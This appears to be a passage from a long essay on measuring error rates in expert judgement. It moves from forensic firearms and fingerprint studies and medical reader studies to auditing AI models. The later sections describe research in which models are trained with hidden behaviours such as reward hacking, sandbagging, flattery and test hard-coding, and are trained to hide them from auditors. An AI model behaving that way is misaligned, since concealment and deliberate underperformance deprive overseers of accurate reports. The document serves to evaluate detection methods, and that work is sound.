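The method works poorly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Some laboratories do not allow eliminations based on fine marks alone, and examiners who made none answered "inconclusive" on almost every non-matching set of bullets. Their failure rate is 26% if r comes from the raw percentages and 99.5% if it comes from the model. If all examiners are cautious, the method also attributes their shared caution to the items. It is useful for measuring disagreement about when to decide, but it can't establish which inconclusive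 answers were justified.

Inconclusive answers also contain information. Examiners gave them for 65% of bullets from different guns but only 20% of bullets from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer was evidence that the guns differed. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, reached the same conclusion. Examiners can also specify that a bullet shows some agreement, but too little for a match. In the study by Monson and colleagues, this answer was about equally common for bullets from the same gun (9.0%) and from different guns (9.4%), so it was no evidence either way, though a jury might think it points towards the defendant's gun. Readers can work this out because the study reported every category of answer.

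### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, separates the ability to discriminate from the willingness to say "match". It assumes that each comparison gives the examiner an impression of similarity, which varies from pair to pair but is higher on average for matching pairs. The examiner declares a match if the impression exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of pair, and the distance between the two averages measures skill:

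d′ = z(share of matching pairs called a match) − z(share of non-matching pairs called a match)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) = 1. An examiner who declares a match for 84% of matching pairs and 16% of non-matching pairs has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. An examiner who declares a match for 50% of matching pairs and 2.3% of non-matching pairs has a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2. The two are equally good at telling the pairs apart, but the second uses a higher threshold for declaring a match, and so makes one-seventh as many false matches and misses more true ones.

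A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false match is ten times as bad as a missed one, and half the pairs match, an examiner with a d′ of 2 who uses the best threshold will declare a match for about 44% of matching pairs and 1.6% of non-matching ones. That examiner is acting reasonably, even though a sensitivity of 44% looks poor by itself.

An examiner who can answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds, one for a match and a lower one for an exclusion. The first examiner above had to choose between a match and an exclusion, and was wrong 16% of the time. If the same examiner, with the same skill, can also answer "inconclusive" and sets the thresholds at the averages for matching and non-matching pairs, both error rates fall to 2.3% and 48% of answers become inconclusive.

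The simple model does not fit the bullet data well. It implies that d′ should be the same whether it is calculated from declared matches or from eliminations, but the matches give 3.2 and the eliminations only 1.5. One likely reason is the laboratory policies against eliminations, and another is that the calculation pools examiners with different thresholds. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking each examiner to rate similarity on a scale. They can then plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (the AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-matching one.

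### Volunteers and missing answers

Error rates also depend on who takes part and which items they answer. Khan and Carriquiry (2022) write in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that every black-box study they know of has relied on volunteers, who may differ from other examiners. They describe the study by Monson and colleagues as requiring participants to belong to the main professional association and work for a public employer, among other conditions. When they examined the CVs of 60 firearms experts involved in court cases, only 38% met both of these conditions.

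Monson and colleagues, however, write that they did not require membership, and that 18 of the 157 examiners who answered the question worked in laboratories without accreditation. They acknowledge that their participants were not a random sample, and explain that rules on human research required them to obtain consent. Khan and Carriquiry reply that researchers could still invite a random sample of the association's members, which would show how many decline.

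Missing answers are a separate problem. About a third of the examiners who signed up for the fingerprint study never took part, and at least as many dropped out of the firearms study. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the remaining firearms examiners left about 35% of their bullet comparisons unanswered over all stages of the study, and at least 17.9% of the non-matching ones in the stage that measured accuracy. If m is the share of answers that are missing,

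true error rate = (1 − m) × error rate on answered items + m × error rate on missing items

Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study in which 17.9% of items were missing. The simulated data had the same reported false-positive rate as the real study, 0.7%, but a true rate of 3.6%. For this to happen, examiners would have to be wrong on about 17% of the missing items, or 24 times as often as on the others.

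Khan and Carriquiry present the simulation as an illustration, and data released later do not fit it. In the data, every examiner who made a false match had answered all the assigned items, whereas in the simulation some examiners who made false matches had left items blank. This makes the scenario less plausible, but nobody knows what the missing answers would have been.

The palm-print study provides some evidence that examiners who skip items make more errors. Examiners working outside the United States made half of its false matches. They were 19% of the examiners in Khan and Carriquiry's analysis but 29% of those who left more than half their items blank (p = 0.049). Examiners from laboratories without accreditation also skipped more (p = 0.031), but two other groups with higher error rates did not. This evidence is weak because there were four tests and both of these p-values are close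 to 0.05. Releasing the list of items assigned to each examiner would allow a much better analysis.

### Too few guns

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that all of them were invalid. They list five flaws. The researchers did not calculate in advance how many examiners and guns they needed, and their examiners, guns and ammunition did not represent casework. They treated inconclusives as correct or ignored them, calculated confidence intervals incorrectly, and did not deal properly with missing answers. (A few studies escaped the third or fifth criticism.)

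The published confidence intervals are too narrow because some guns leave marks that are much easier to distinguish than others. The firearms study used 27 Beretta pistols of the same model. When cartridge cases came from different guns, the share that examiners correctly eliminated ranged from 26% to 86%, depending on the pistol. Thousands of comparisons using a few dozen guns therefore provide much less information than the same number of comparisons using different guns each time. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that a valid 95% interval for the false-positive rate on cartridge cases would extend to at least 18%, not the published 1.6%.

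That is close to the upper limit for 18 independent pairs of guns with no false matches. The 37 guns used for cartridge cases can make only 18 separate pairs. The calculation seems to allow for the worst case, in which errors depend almost entirely on which two guns are compared. The actual errors might justify a narrower interval, but the published interval leaves out differences between guns.

Monson and colleagues say their error rates may be an upper bound, because their items were harder than most casework. Difficult items push the error rate up, but careful volunteers and frequent inconclusive answers push it down, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* calls the method valid because definite conclusions are rarely wrong. Carriquiry, one of the field's critics, told Undark that comparing firearms is not junk science and that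 the subjective approach is the problem. The data show that examiners aren't guessing, since they declared a match for 77% of bullets from the same gun and 0.7% of bullets from different guns, but they don't give an error rate that a court could apply to a particular laboratory and type of gun.

### Tests hidden in casework

Examiners who know they are in a study may behave differently, so since 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center has added mock cases to its firearms examiners' normal work. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 such cases with 570 determinations. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but examiners judged 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer to be inconclusive. Even if all 570 determinations had been definite, zero errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%.

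Making a convincing mock case is difficult. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*. The laboratory gives a gift card to examiners who spot a test, and those who mistake a real case for a test have to pay the director a dollar.

These failures created a natural experiment. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, compared tests that examiners had recognised with tests they had not. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested. In signal detection terms, they may have moved their thresholds apart, which would lower the error rate in a study without any improvement in skill.

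The evidence for this is limited. In each of the two groups, bullets and cartridge cases, only three of 11 examiners recognised the tests. Those who did may have been more cautious in general, or the items that looked artificial may have been harder to compare. Undark reports that the journal has opened an investigation into the paper after complaints. Dror, whose experiments on bias are described below, wrote that the Houston data refute black-box studies as a whole, which is too much to conclude from one laboratory. Luby and Kadane mention the opposite possibility, that examiners take more risks in a study because nobody's freedom depends on the answer.

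A hidden test is still the most direct way to measure performance in normal work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how Houston extended the method to toxicology and fingerprints without substantially increasing its budget. Smaller laboratories without a separate quality division would find this harder, since someone other than the examiners has to prepare the cases. Laboratories could share that work and combine their results, which would provide more data than the 51 firearms cases.

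### What examiners know about the case

Most black-box studies give examiners no information about the crime, but in casework an examiner may know that the suspect has confessed or that a colleague has declared a match. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror tested whether such information changes decisions.

In an experiment published in 2006, Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron found, for each of five fingerprint experts, a pair of prints that the expert had matched in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague told each expert that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, then asked the expert to ignore this and judge the prints. Only one declared a match again. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

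Five experts is a small sample, and the story about Mayfield was an unusually strong suggestion. In a second experiment, Dror and Charlton used more ordinary information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six experts each judged eight pairs they had judged before. They changed 4 of 24 decisions when given such information and 2 of 24 when not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two changes made without new information show that experts do not always repeat their own decisions, which is why a study of bias needs a control group.

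Bias can also affect verification. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) cites a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if examiners who didn't know the first conclusion disagreed with it in 20% of cases, examiners who knew it would disagree in about 5%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study measured disagreement rather than error because the true answers were unknown, but a second examiner who rarely disagrees will miss many of the first one's mistakes.

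A laboratory can reduce these effects by withholding information the comparison doesn't require and having examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. Error rates from black-box studies apply to examiners who work without case information or verification. In casework, biasing information may increase errors while independent verification reduces them, so the error rate could be higher or lower than in the studies.

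### Reader studies in medicine

Radiologists and pathologists also judge images from experience, and medical researchers usually test them with a multi-reader, multi-case study. In its standard form, every reader judges every case. If the study compares two imaging methods, every reader judges every case with both.

Researchers can then split the variance as in a generalizability study. With R readers and C cases, the variance of the average accuracy is

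V(reader)/R + V(case)/C + V(remainder)/(R × C)

The remainder includes cases that are hard only for certain readers. Suppose 100 readers each judge the same 20 cases and are right 82% of the time, and the variances are 0.01 for readers, 0.04 for cases and 0.10 for the remainder. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the small number of cases. Someone who treated the 2,000 answers as independent would calculate 0.9 points. Cuellar and colleagues recommend that firearms researchers use free software from the FDA that does the correct calculation.

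*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015) shows how much accuracy can vary with the type of case. Joann Elmore and colleagues divided 240 cases into four sets of 60 and assigned each of 115 pathologists to one set. Each pathologist judged all 60 cases in the set, giving 6,900 diagnoses in total. The reference label was the consensus of three experienced pathologists. In the table, atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer, and carcinoma in situ means cancer confined to the milk ducts.

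| Panel's diagnosis | Diagnoses | Same as panel | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 663 | 96% | – | 4% |

Pathologists rarely missed invasive cancer but disagreed with the panel on more than half of the diagnoses of atypia. Not all of these disagreements are errors, because some atypia may fall on a boundary that pathologists define differently. The panel also had no record of the right answer, unlike the researchers who fired the bullets, and its three members initially agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases.

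Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel on 75% of diagnoses, but that average depends on the mix of cases, and the researchers had deliberately included many with atypia. When Elmore and colleagues later weighted the results by how common each diagnosis is among US breast biopsies, the estimated agreement rose to 92%, although the pathologists' performance on each type of case was unchanged.

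## Error-rate studies for judgements about AI

A forensic scientist who fires a test bullet knows which gun it came from. Someone who trains a language model to flatter its users has a similar advantage, and can count how often other people or LLM judges notice the flattery. That count gives an error rate for judgements about ordinary AI models only if four conditions hold:

1. Researchers can make items whose answers they know.
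2. Those items resemble the ones that people judge in practice.
3. The raters who take the test resemble the raters who do the real judging.
4. Raters behave during the test as they would at work.

If the first condition fails, the study miscounts errors. If one of the others fails, the count may be right, but it applies to different items, raters or circumstances.

None of the studies below is a full error-rate study of interpretability experts. Some test whether auditors can find a behaviour planted in a model, and others test whether software can find a known mechanism inside one. Paulo and Belrose also came close when they took an intruder test themselves, but the known answer was which passage did not activate a feature, not whether a description of the feature was correct.

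### Planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second group that doesn't know the behaviour tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. One technique from that study is to make the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things the model was trained to leave out of its own answers.

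Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same objective, so their results are only weak evidence of how they would have done on another one.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour, which gave 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models further, using one of two methods, which made them less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

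The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used any extra tool the researchers had given it, and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An LLM classifier counted the run as a success if any guess matched that behaviour. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
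| Chat, and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of another auditing program's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall. They helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model, the agent found it in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without. On models that hard-code answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A reader can therefore have an accurate feature description and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

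### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the study can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The scoring rule also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that ignored the model and always submitted the same ten common faults would succeed in 21% of runs if those faults covered three of the 14 behaviours. The agent's average success rate on the hardest quarter of the models was 22.2%, so it matters how many of those successes were lucky guesses. Comparisons between tools are safer, because lucky guesses raise the success rate with every tool.

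Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary conversations into the training data for half of their models to keep the models' behaviour normal elsewhere. They could easily add clean models by training them on those conversations alone, and could allow the agent to answer that it found nothing.

One blinded game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include benign models. A team examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase, the team classified only one model correctly and flagged all three benign ones. Three false alarms out of three are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as low as 29%, and the organisers had given some of the benign models odd habits to make them look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

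### What the organisers know

The organisers of an auditing game know what they trained a model on, but they may not know everything it learned. After their first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of a sample of transcripts, the audited model finished its answer and then wrote an invented reply from the user. They traced the problem to a mistake in the data for one of the two methods of training against disclosure, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples ended with the wrong speaker. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor who accurately reported the invented replies would have been marked wrong because the answer key did not include them.

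A planted behaviour can also spread beyond the situations in the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a model on recipes, about 30% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model also gave other kinds of dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. A grader whose answer key listed only "poisons fish recipes" would mark "gives harmful advice" as a mistake, although the latter describes the model's behaviour better.

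Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring what a model does after training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama. It's much harder to confirm that a model has no other unusual behaviour, so an apparent false alarm may sometimes be a discovery. Organisers should therefore follow up reported behaviours before counting them as errors. Sheshadri and colleagues followed up the other behaviours their scan had flagged and couldn't reproduce them reliably in about 17,000 new responses.

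### Networks with known circuits

A circuit is the set of components in a network that carry out a particular computation. Researchers usually have to infer circuits, but they can also build a network around one. The program Tracr translates a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The algorithm is known exactly, but the resulting network looks unlike a trained one. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues explain in *InterpBench* (2024), most of its weights and activations are zero, and no component represents several things at once.

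Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same algorithms. During training they ran the network on one input and replaced the activation of one component with its value from a second input. The output had to change exactly as expected from the algorithm if the component belonged to the circuit, and stay the same if it didn't. An earlier version of this training lacked the second requirement, and its networks did part of the computation outside the intended circuit. *InterpBench* contains 86 of the new networks, and their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

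Some connections in these networks belong to the circuit and the rest don't, so a method that searches for circuits can be scored on false positives as well as misses. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, did better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). If one picks a score from each method at random, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons relied on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and had not clearly shown which of the two methods was better.

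Even here the answer key is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did for some components. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that can't find circuits in such small networks is unlikely to find them in a large language model. But they note that small changes to these networks' activations have unusually little effect on the output, possibly because of the way they trained the networks. They say this may explain why some methods did badly, in which case a method could fail on these networks and still work on ordinary ones. Each network also performs only one task and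 has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them.

### Whether planted properties are easier to find

The best evidence on this question comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They looked up which words these differences corresponded to, and also added the differences to the model's activations while it wrote. The resulting words and text often resembled the training material.

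An agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the 33 models, and for 82% when it couldn't ask any questions. An agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times, identified the topic for 39%.

Training a model to be a general chat assistant left few or no such traces. The traces also largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. A method that compares activations before and after training will therefore look better on narrowly trained models than on models that acquired their properties through ordinary training.

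Detection is also harder in these tests because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal the planted behaviour, whereas a behaviour that arises by accident may be visible to anyone who asks the right question. The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose problem arose naturally.

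Planted behaviours can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, and they can help to compare methods if the ranking holds across several ways of planting. They don't show how often a method detects natural properties. Natural defects whose cause somebody later traced, such as the invented user replies in *AuditBench*, would be better for estimating that rate. Researchers could collect such cases, give auditors both the uncorrected and the corrected models, and see which they flag.

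### Who takes the test

The third condition is hard to meet for human experts. Khan and Carriquiry point out that little is known about the people who examine forensic evidence, since two days of training can be enough to qualify as an expert witness in the United States. Without a list of examiners, nobody can say what a representative sample would look like. The same is true of people who judge features and transcripts. In many of the human checks described in earlier sections, the judges were the authors, who know more about the task than most readers and have an interest in the result.

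Raters' expertise can considerably change their judgements. When Kutsyk and Zieliński checked an LLM judge, the first author agreed with it at a kappa of 0.61, but the majority vote of three volunteers agreed with it at only 0.31. The volunteers rated only some of the items, so the figures are not perfectly comparable.

LLM judges can meet this condition much more easily, because the same model with the same prompt can take the test and do the real work. The measured error rate then applies only to that model and prompt. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt creates a new rater, and Sunkavalli's essay scores show how far a new version can differ from the old one. Evaluators also have to count unusable responses, which raise the same problem as the comparisons that forensic examiners leave blank.

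### Whether raters behave normally

An auditor in an auditing game usually knows that there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed their agent to identify a planted behaviour, but someone who audits a model before its release doesn't know whether it has one. In signal-detection terms, the game may lower the auditor's threshold for reporting a problem, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Forensic examiners in Houston, by contrast, seem to have answered "inconclusive" more often when they recognised a test.

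Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2017), in *Black Box and White Box Forensic Examiner Evaluations*, advise designers of such studies to keep test procedures as close as possible to normal ones. This is easy with LLM judges. An evaluator can mix items with known answers into the ordinary ones, using the same format and prompt, and score only the known items. These must not stand out, because a judge could then treat them differently. Some of Chen's simple rules, for example, could separate active from inactive passages by the marks alone. Human raters can receive hidden items too, if a colleague prepares them, but they are more likely to recognise an item they have seen discussed or published.

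### Checking a whole judging pipeline

Even when researchers know the planted behaviour, they need a judge to decide whether an auditor's answer matches it. Kutsyk and Zieliński used three LLM judges to compare two methods of training a model to describe its own hidden behaviour, the existing Introspection Adapters (IA) and their own method, SAR. For each method, they collected 500 self-descriptions from each of eight models, seven with hidden behaviours and one without. The first judge decided whether each description matched the behaviour. The second sorted those that didn't into categories such as invented behaviours and statements that any chatbot might make. The third decided whether a correct description was broad ("I give false answers") or just repeated an example from the training data.

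Checking each decision separately could miss errors in how the decisions combine. If a label requires three correct decisions, and each is independently right 90% of the time, the label is right only 73% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore checked the final labels they had used to calculate their results. They sampled 173, 97 and 69 responses for the three judges. The raters were the first author, three volunteers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of them saw the judge's verdict or which method had produced a response.

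Agreement between the judges and the majority of the raters was moderate at best, with kappas of 0.53 for matches, 0.38 for invented behaviours and 0.15 for broad descriptions. The researchers then used the raters' votes to correct the published figures. For matches,

corrected rate = j × a + (1 − j) × b

where j is the share of responses that the judge called a match, a is the share of raters' votes that confirm those matches, and b is the share of votes that find a match among the responses the judge rejected. The table shows what happened to some of the results. "German cities" is a model trained to answer with the former German names of cities, which then began to bring up German nationalism. "Obvious lies" is a model trained to give false answers to trivia questions.

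| Result | LLM judges | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented behaviours, all models | IA 59%, SAR 29% | IA 59%, SAR 35% |
| Matches, German cities | IA 9%, SAR 3% | IA 15%, SAR 40% |
| Broad descriptions, German cities | IA 37, SAR 13 | IA about 4, SAR about 11 |
| Broad descriptions, obvious lies | IA 0, SAR 420 | IA 0, SAR about 110 to 150 |

The claim that SAR produces fewer invented behaviours still holds, though the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7, or to 1.3 if only the volunteers' votes are counted. The ranking of the two methods by matches is unchanged for six of the seven behaviours. These comparisons are much more informative than the three kappas, because a judge with mediocre agreement can still support one conclusion and not another.

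Some of the corrections are very uncertain. For SAR on German cities, the judge called only 3% of responses a match, so the corrected figure depends almost entirely on b. The raters saw only about seven of the responses the judge had rejected. If they had all judged one of those seven differently, the corrected rate would have moved by about 14 percentage points. The rise from 3% to 40% is good evidence that the judge missed many matches, but not that 40% is the right figure.

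The correction for invented behaviours also covers only part of the pipeline. It keeps the first judge's count of non-matching responses and corrects only how the second judge sorted them. If the first judge accepted an invented behaviour as a match, the correction would miss it. This probably happened sometimes. The third sample contained only accepted responses, but in 23% of their votes, raters judged that the response didn't report the planted behaviour at all. Asking the raters to sort a random sample of all responses into the final categories would avoid this gap.

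### A study of feature explanations

A study of the judgement "this explanation fits this feature" would first define "fits". For example, an explanation could fit if the feature is active on at least 80% of the passages that match the explanation, and at least 80% of the passages that activate the feature match the explanation. The people who will use the explanations should choose the thresholds, since someone who wants a detector needs higher ones than someone exploring a model.

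Each item pairs a feature with an explanation. Researchers can know the right answer for features that respond to something a program can recognise, such as Arabic script or dates. They can also make artificial features by writing a rule, applying it to a large collection of text and adding noise to make the activations look natural. The rule might include an exception, such as "mathematics except algebra", because real features have such gaps. Gupta and colleagues mention FIND, a benchmark in which tools query an unknown function and must describe it. For concepts that no program can recognise, researchers could commission passages with and without the concept and have people check them.

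The false pairs should include mistakes that explainers really make, just as the FBI's fingerprint study included similar prints from different people. For a feature that is active on divorce judgments, they could look like this:

| Explanation shown | Type of item |
|---|---|
| "Divorce judgments" | True |
| "Maritime insurance clauses" | False, unrelated |
| "Legal language" | False, too broad |
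| "Divorce judgments that award custody of a child" | False, too narrow |
| "The words 'spouse' and 'decree'" | False, vocabulary instead of topic |

Each type of item needs its own error rate, because an average over all types would depend on the mix. The mix should also be kept secret from raters, so that they can't work out how many explanations they ought to reject.

Raters should see the kind of evidence they would see at work, including passages from the feature's whole activation range and some on which it is inactive. The sessions should be double-blind, and raters can answer "fits", "doesn't fit" or "inconclusive". The study should report all three answers separately for true and false pairs, and calculate the error rates twice, counting inconclusive answers first as correct and then as errors.

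Suppose the study has 300 true pairs, 300 false pairs and 12 human raters. If three raters judge each pair, each rater judges 150 pairs. If each rater also repeats 15 of these some weeks later, and a judgement takes five minutes, the work takes each rater about 14 hours. The researchers should assign pairs so that every two raters share some, since otherwise they couldn't tell a strict rater from one who received harder pairs. Each LLM judge can judge all 600 pairs. The LLM judges' repeats should use newly drawn passages as well as identical ones, because experiments by van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the choice of passages causes more variation than repeated calls on the same passages would reveal.

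### How many items are enough

If a rater's false-positive rate is p, the probability of making no errors on n independent false items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A rater who makes no errors on 300 false items therefore has a false-positive rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The 95% upper limit after n items without an error is about 3/n. An upper limit of 1% requires about 300 items if the rater makes no errors, 473 with one error, and 628 with two.

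The calculation assumes independent judgements, but errors may be correlated when several judgements come from the same rater or concern the same pair. The next table applies the formula Kohli used for panels of judges to each such group and adds up the results. It covers 300 judgements of false pairs with no errors. ρ is a hypothetical correlation between errors in the same group.

| Source of the 300 judgements | Effective number | Upper limit |
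|---|---|---|
| 300 raters, one different pair each | 300 | 1.0% |
| 10 raters, 30 different pairs each, ρ = 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 30 pairs, 10 raters each, ρ = 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 pairs, 10 identical answers each, ρ = 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If an LLM judge rejects 300 different false pairs, the limit of 1% on its error rate applies only to that judge and to pairs like those. The result provides little evidence about other LLM judges because only one was tested. Similarly, 300 features from one model provide little evidence about features in other models. If the pairs came from 30 models, with ten false pairs from each, and errors within a model had a correlation of 0.05, the limit would be 1.4%.

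A study with no errors on the false pairs can't estimate ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. The researchers would have to take ρ from a pilot with harder pairs or from mistakes on the true pairs, and either value might differ from the ρ for the study's false pairs. This is a good reason to include false pairs difficult enough to cause some errors.

The same arithmetic makes human audits of whole models very slow to validate. In the game by Taylor and colleagues, the team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, or 32 per model. Auditing 300 clean models at that pace would take 9,600 hours, more than five years of full-time work. An automated auditor could audit that many models, but its error rate wouldn't apply to human auditors.

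### Weighting judges by their record

A study's organisers can also use a test with known answers to decide how much weight to give each rater. In 1991, Roger Cooke published the best-known method for doing this with experts who estimate uncertain quantities. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. In the expert's view, the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. Some questions are test questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't.

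The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke compares these expected shares pᵢ with the observed shares sᵢ over N test questions:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability, under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

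For example, suppose that of 20 true values, 1, 8, 10 and 1 fall into expert A's four ranges, and 5 fall into each of expert B's. A's calibration score is 0.97. B's is about 0.0001, because half of the true values lie outside the range that B was 90% sure of. Even if B's ranges were narrow enough to double B's information score, B would have almost no influence on the result.

The method could suit LLM judges that estimate quantities. METR, for example, needs to know how long its tasks take people. Judges could give a range for the time each task takes, and METR could weight the judges by how well they estimated tasks that people had already completed under timed conditions. The recorded times must not be in the judges' training data, or the test would measure memory.

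A judge's calibration score depends partly on the number of test questions, and an evaluator can easily ask an LLM judge a thousand. Suppose a judge is slightly overconfident, and the true values fall into its four ranges 7%, 43%, 43% and 7% of the time. Its calibration score would be 0.66 with 100 questions but 0.001 with 1,000. The judge is no worse, but the larger test is sensitive enough to detect a trivial fault. Evaluators should therefore score every judge on the same moderate number of questions, because the method may otherwise reject useful judges.

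Cooke's method doesn't directly apply to verdicts such as "fits" and "doesn't fit", because they have no ranges to calibrate. For these verdicts, an evaluator can put each judge's measured error rates into Bayes' rule. Dawid and Skene's method does the same with estimated error rates.

However, weighting judges by their individual records can't fix the errors they share, and weighting by accuracy hardly helped Kohli's panel. A better solution is to show every LLM judge the same 300 false pairs and count how often two judges accept the same false explanation. If two judges each accept 30 of the pairs and their errors are independent, they should both accept about three of the same ones. If they accept 25 of the same ones, the second judge's approval adds very little to the first's.
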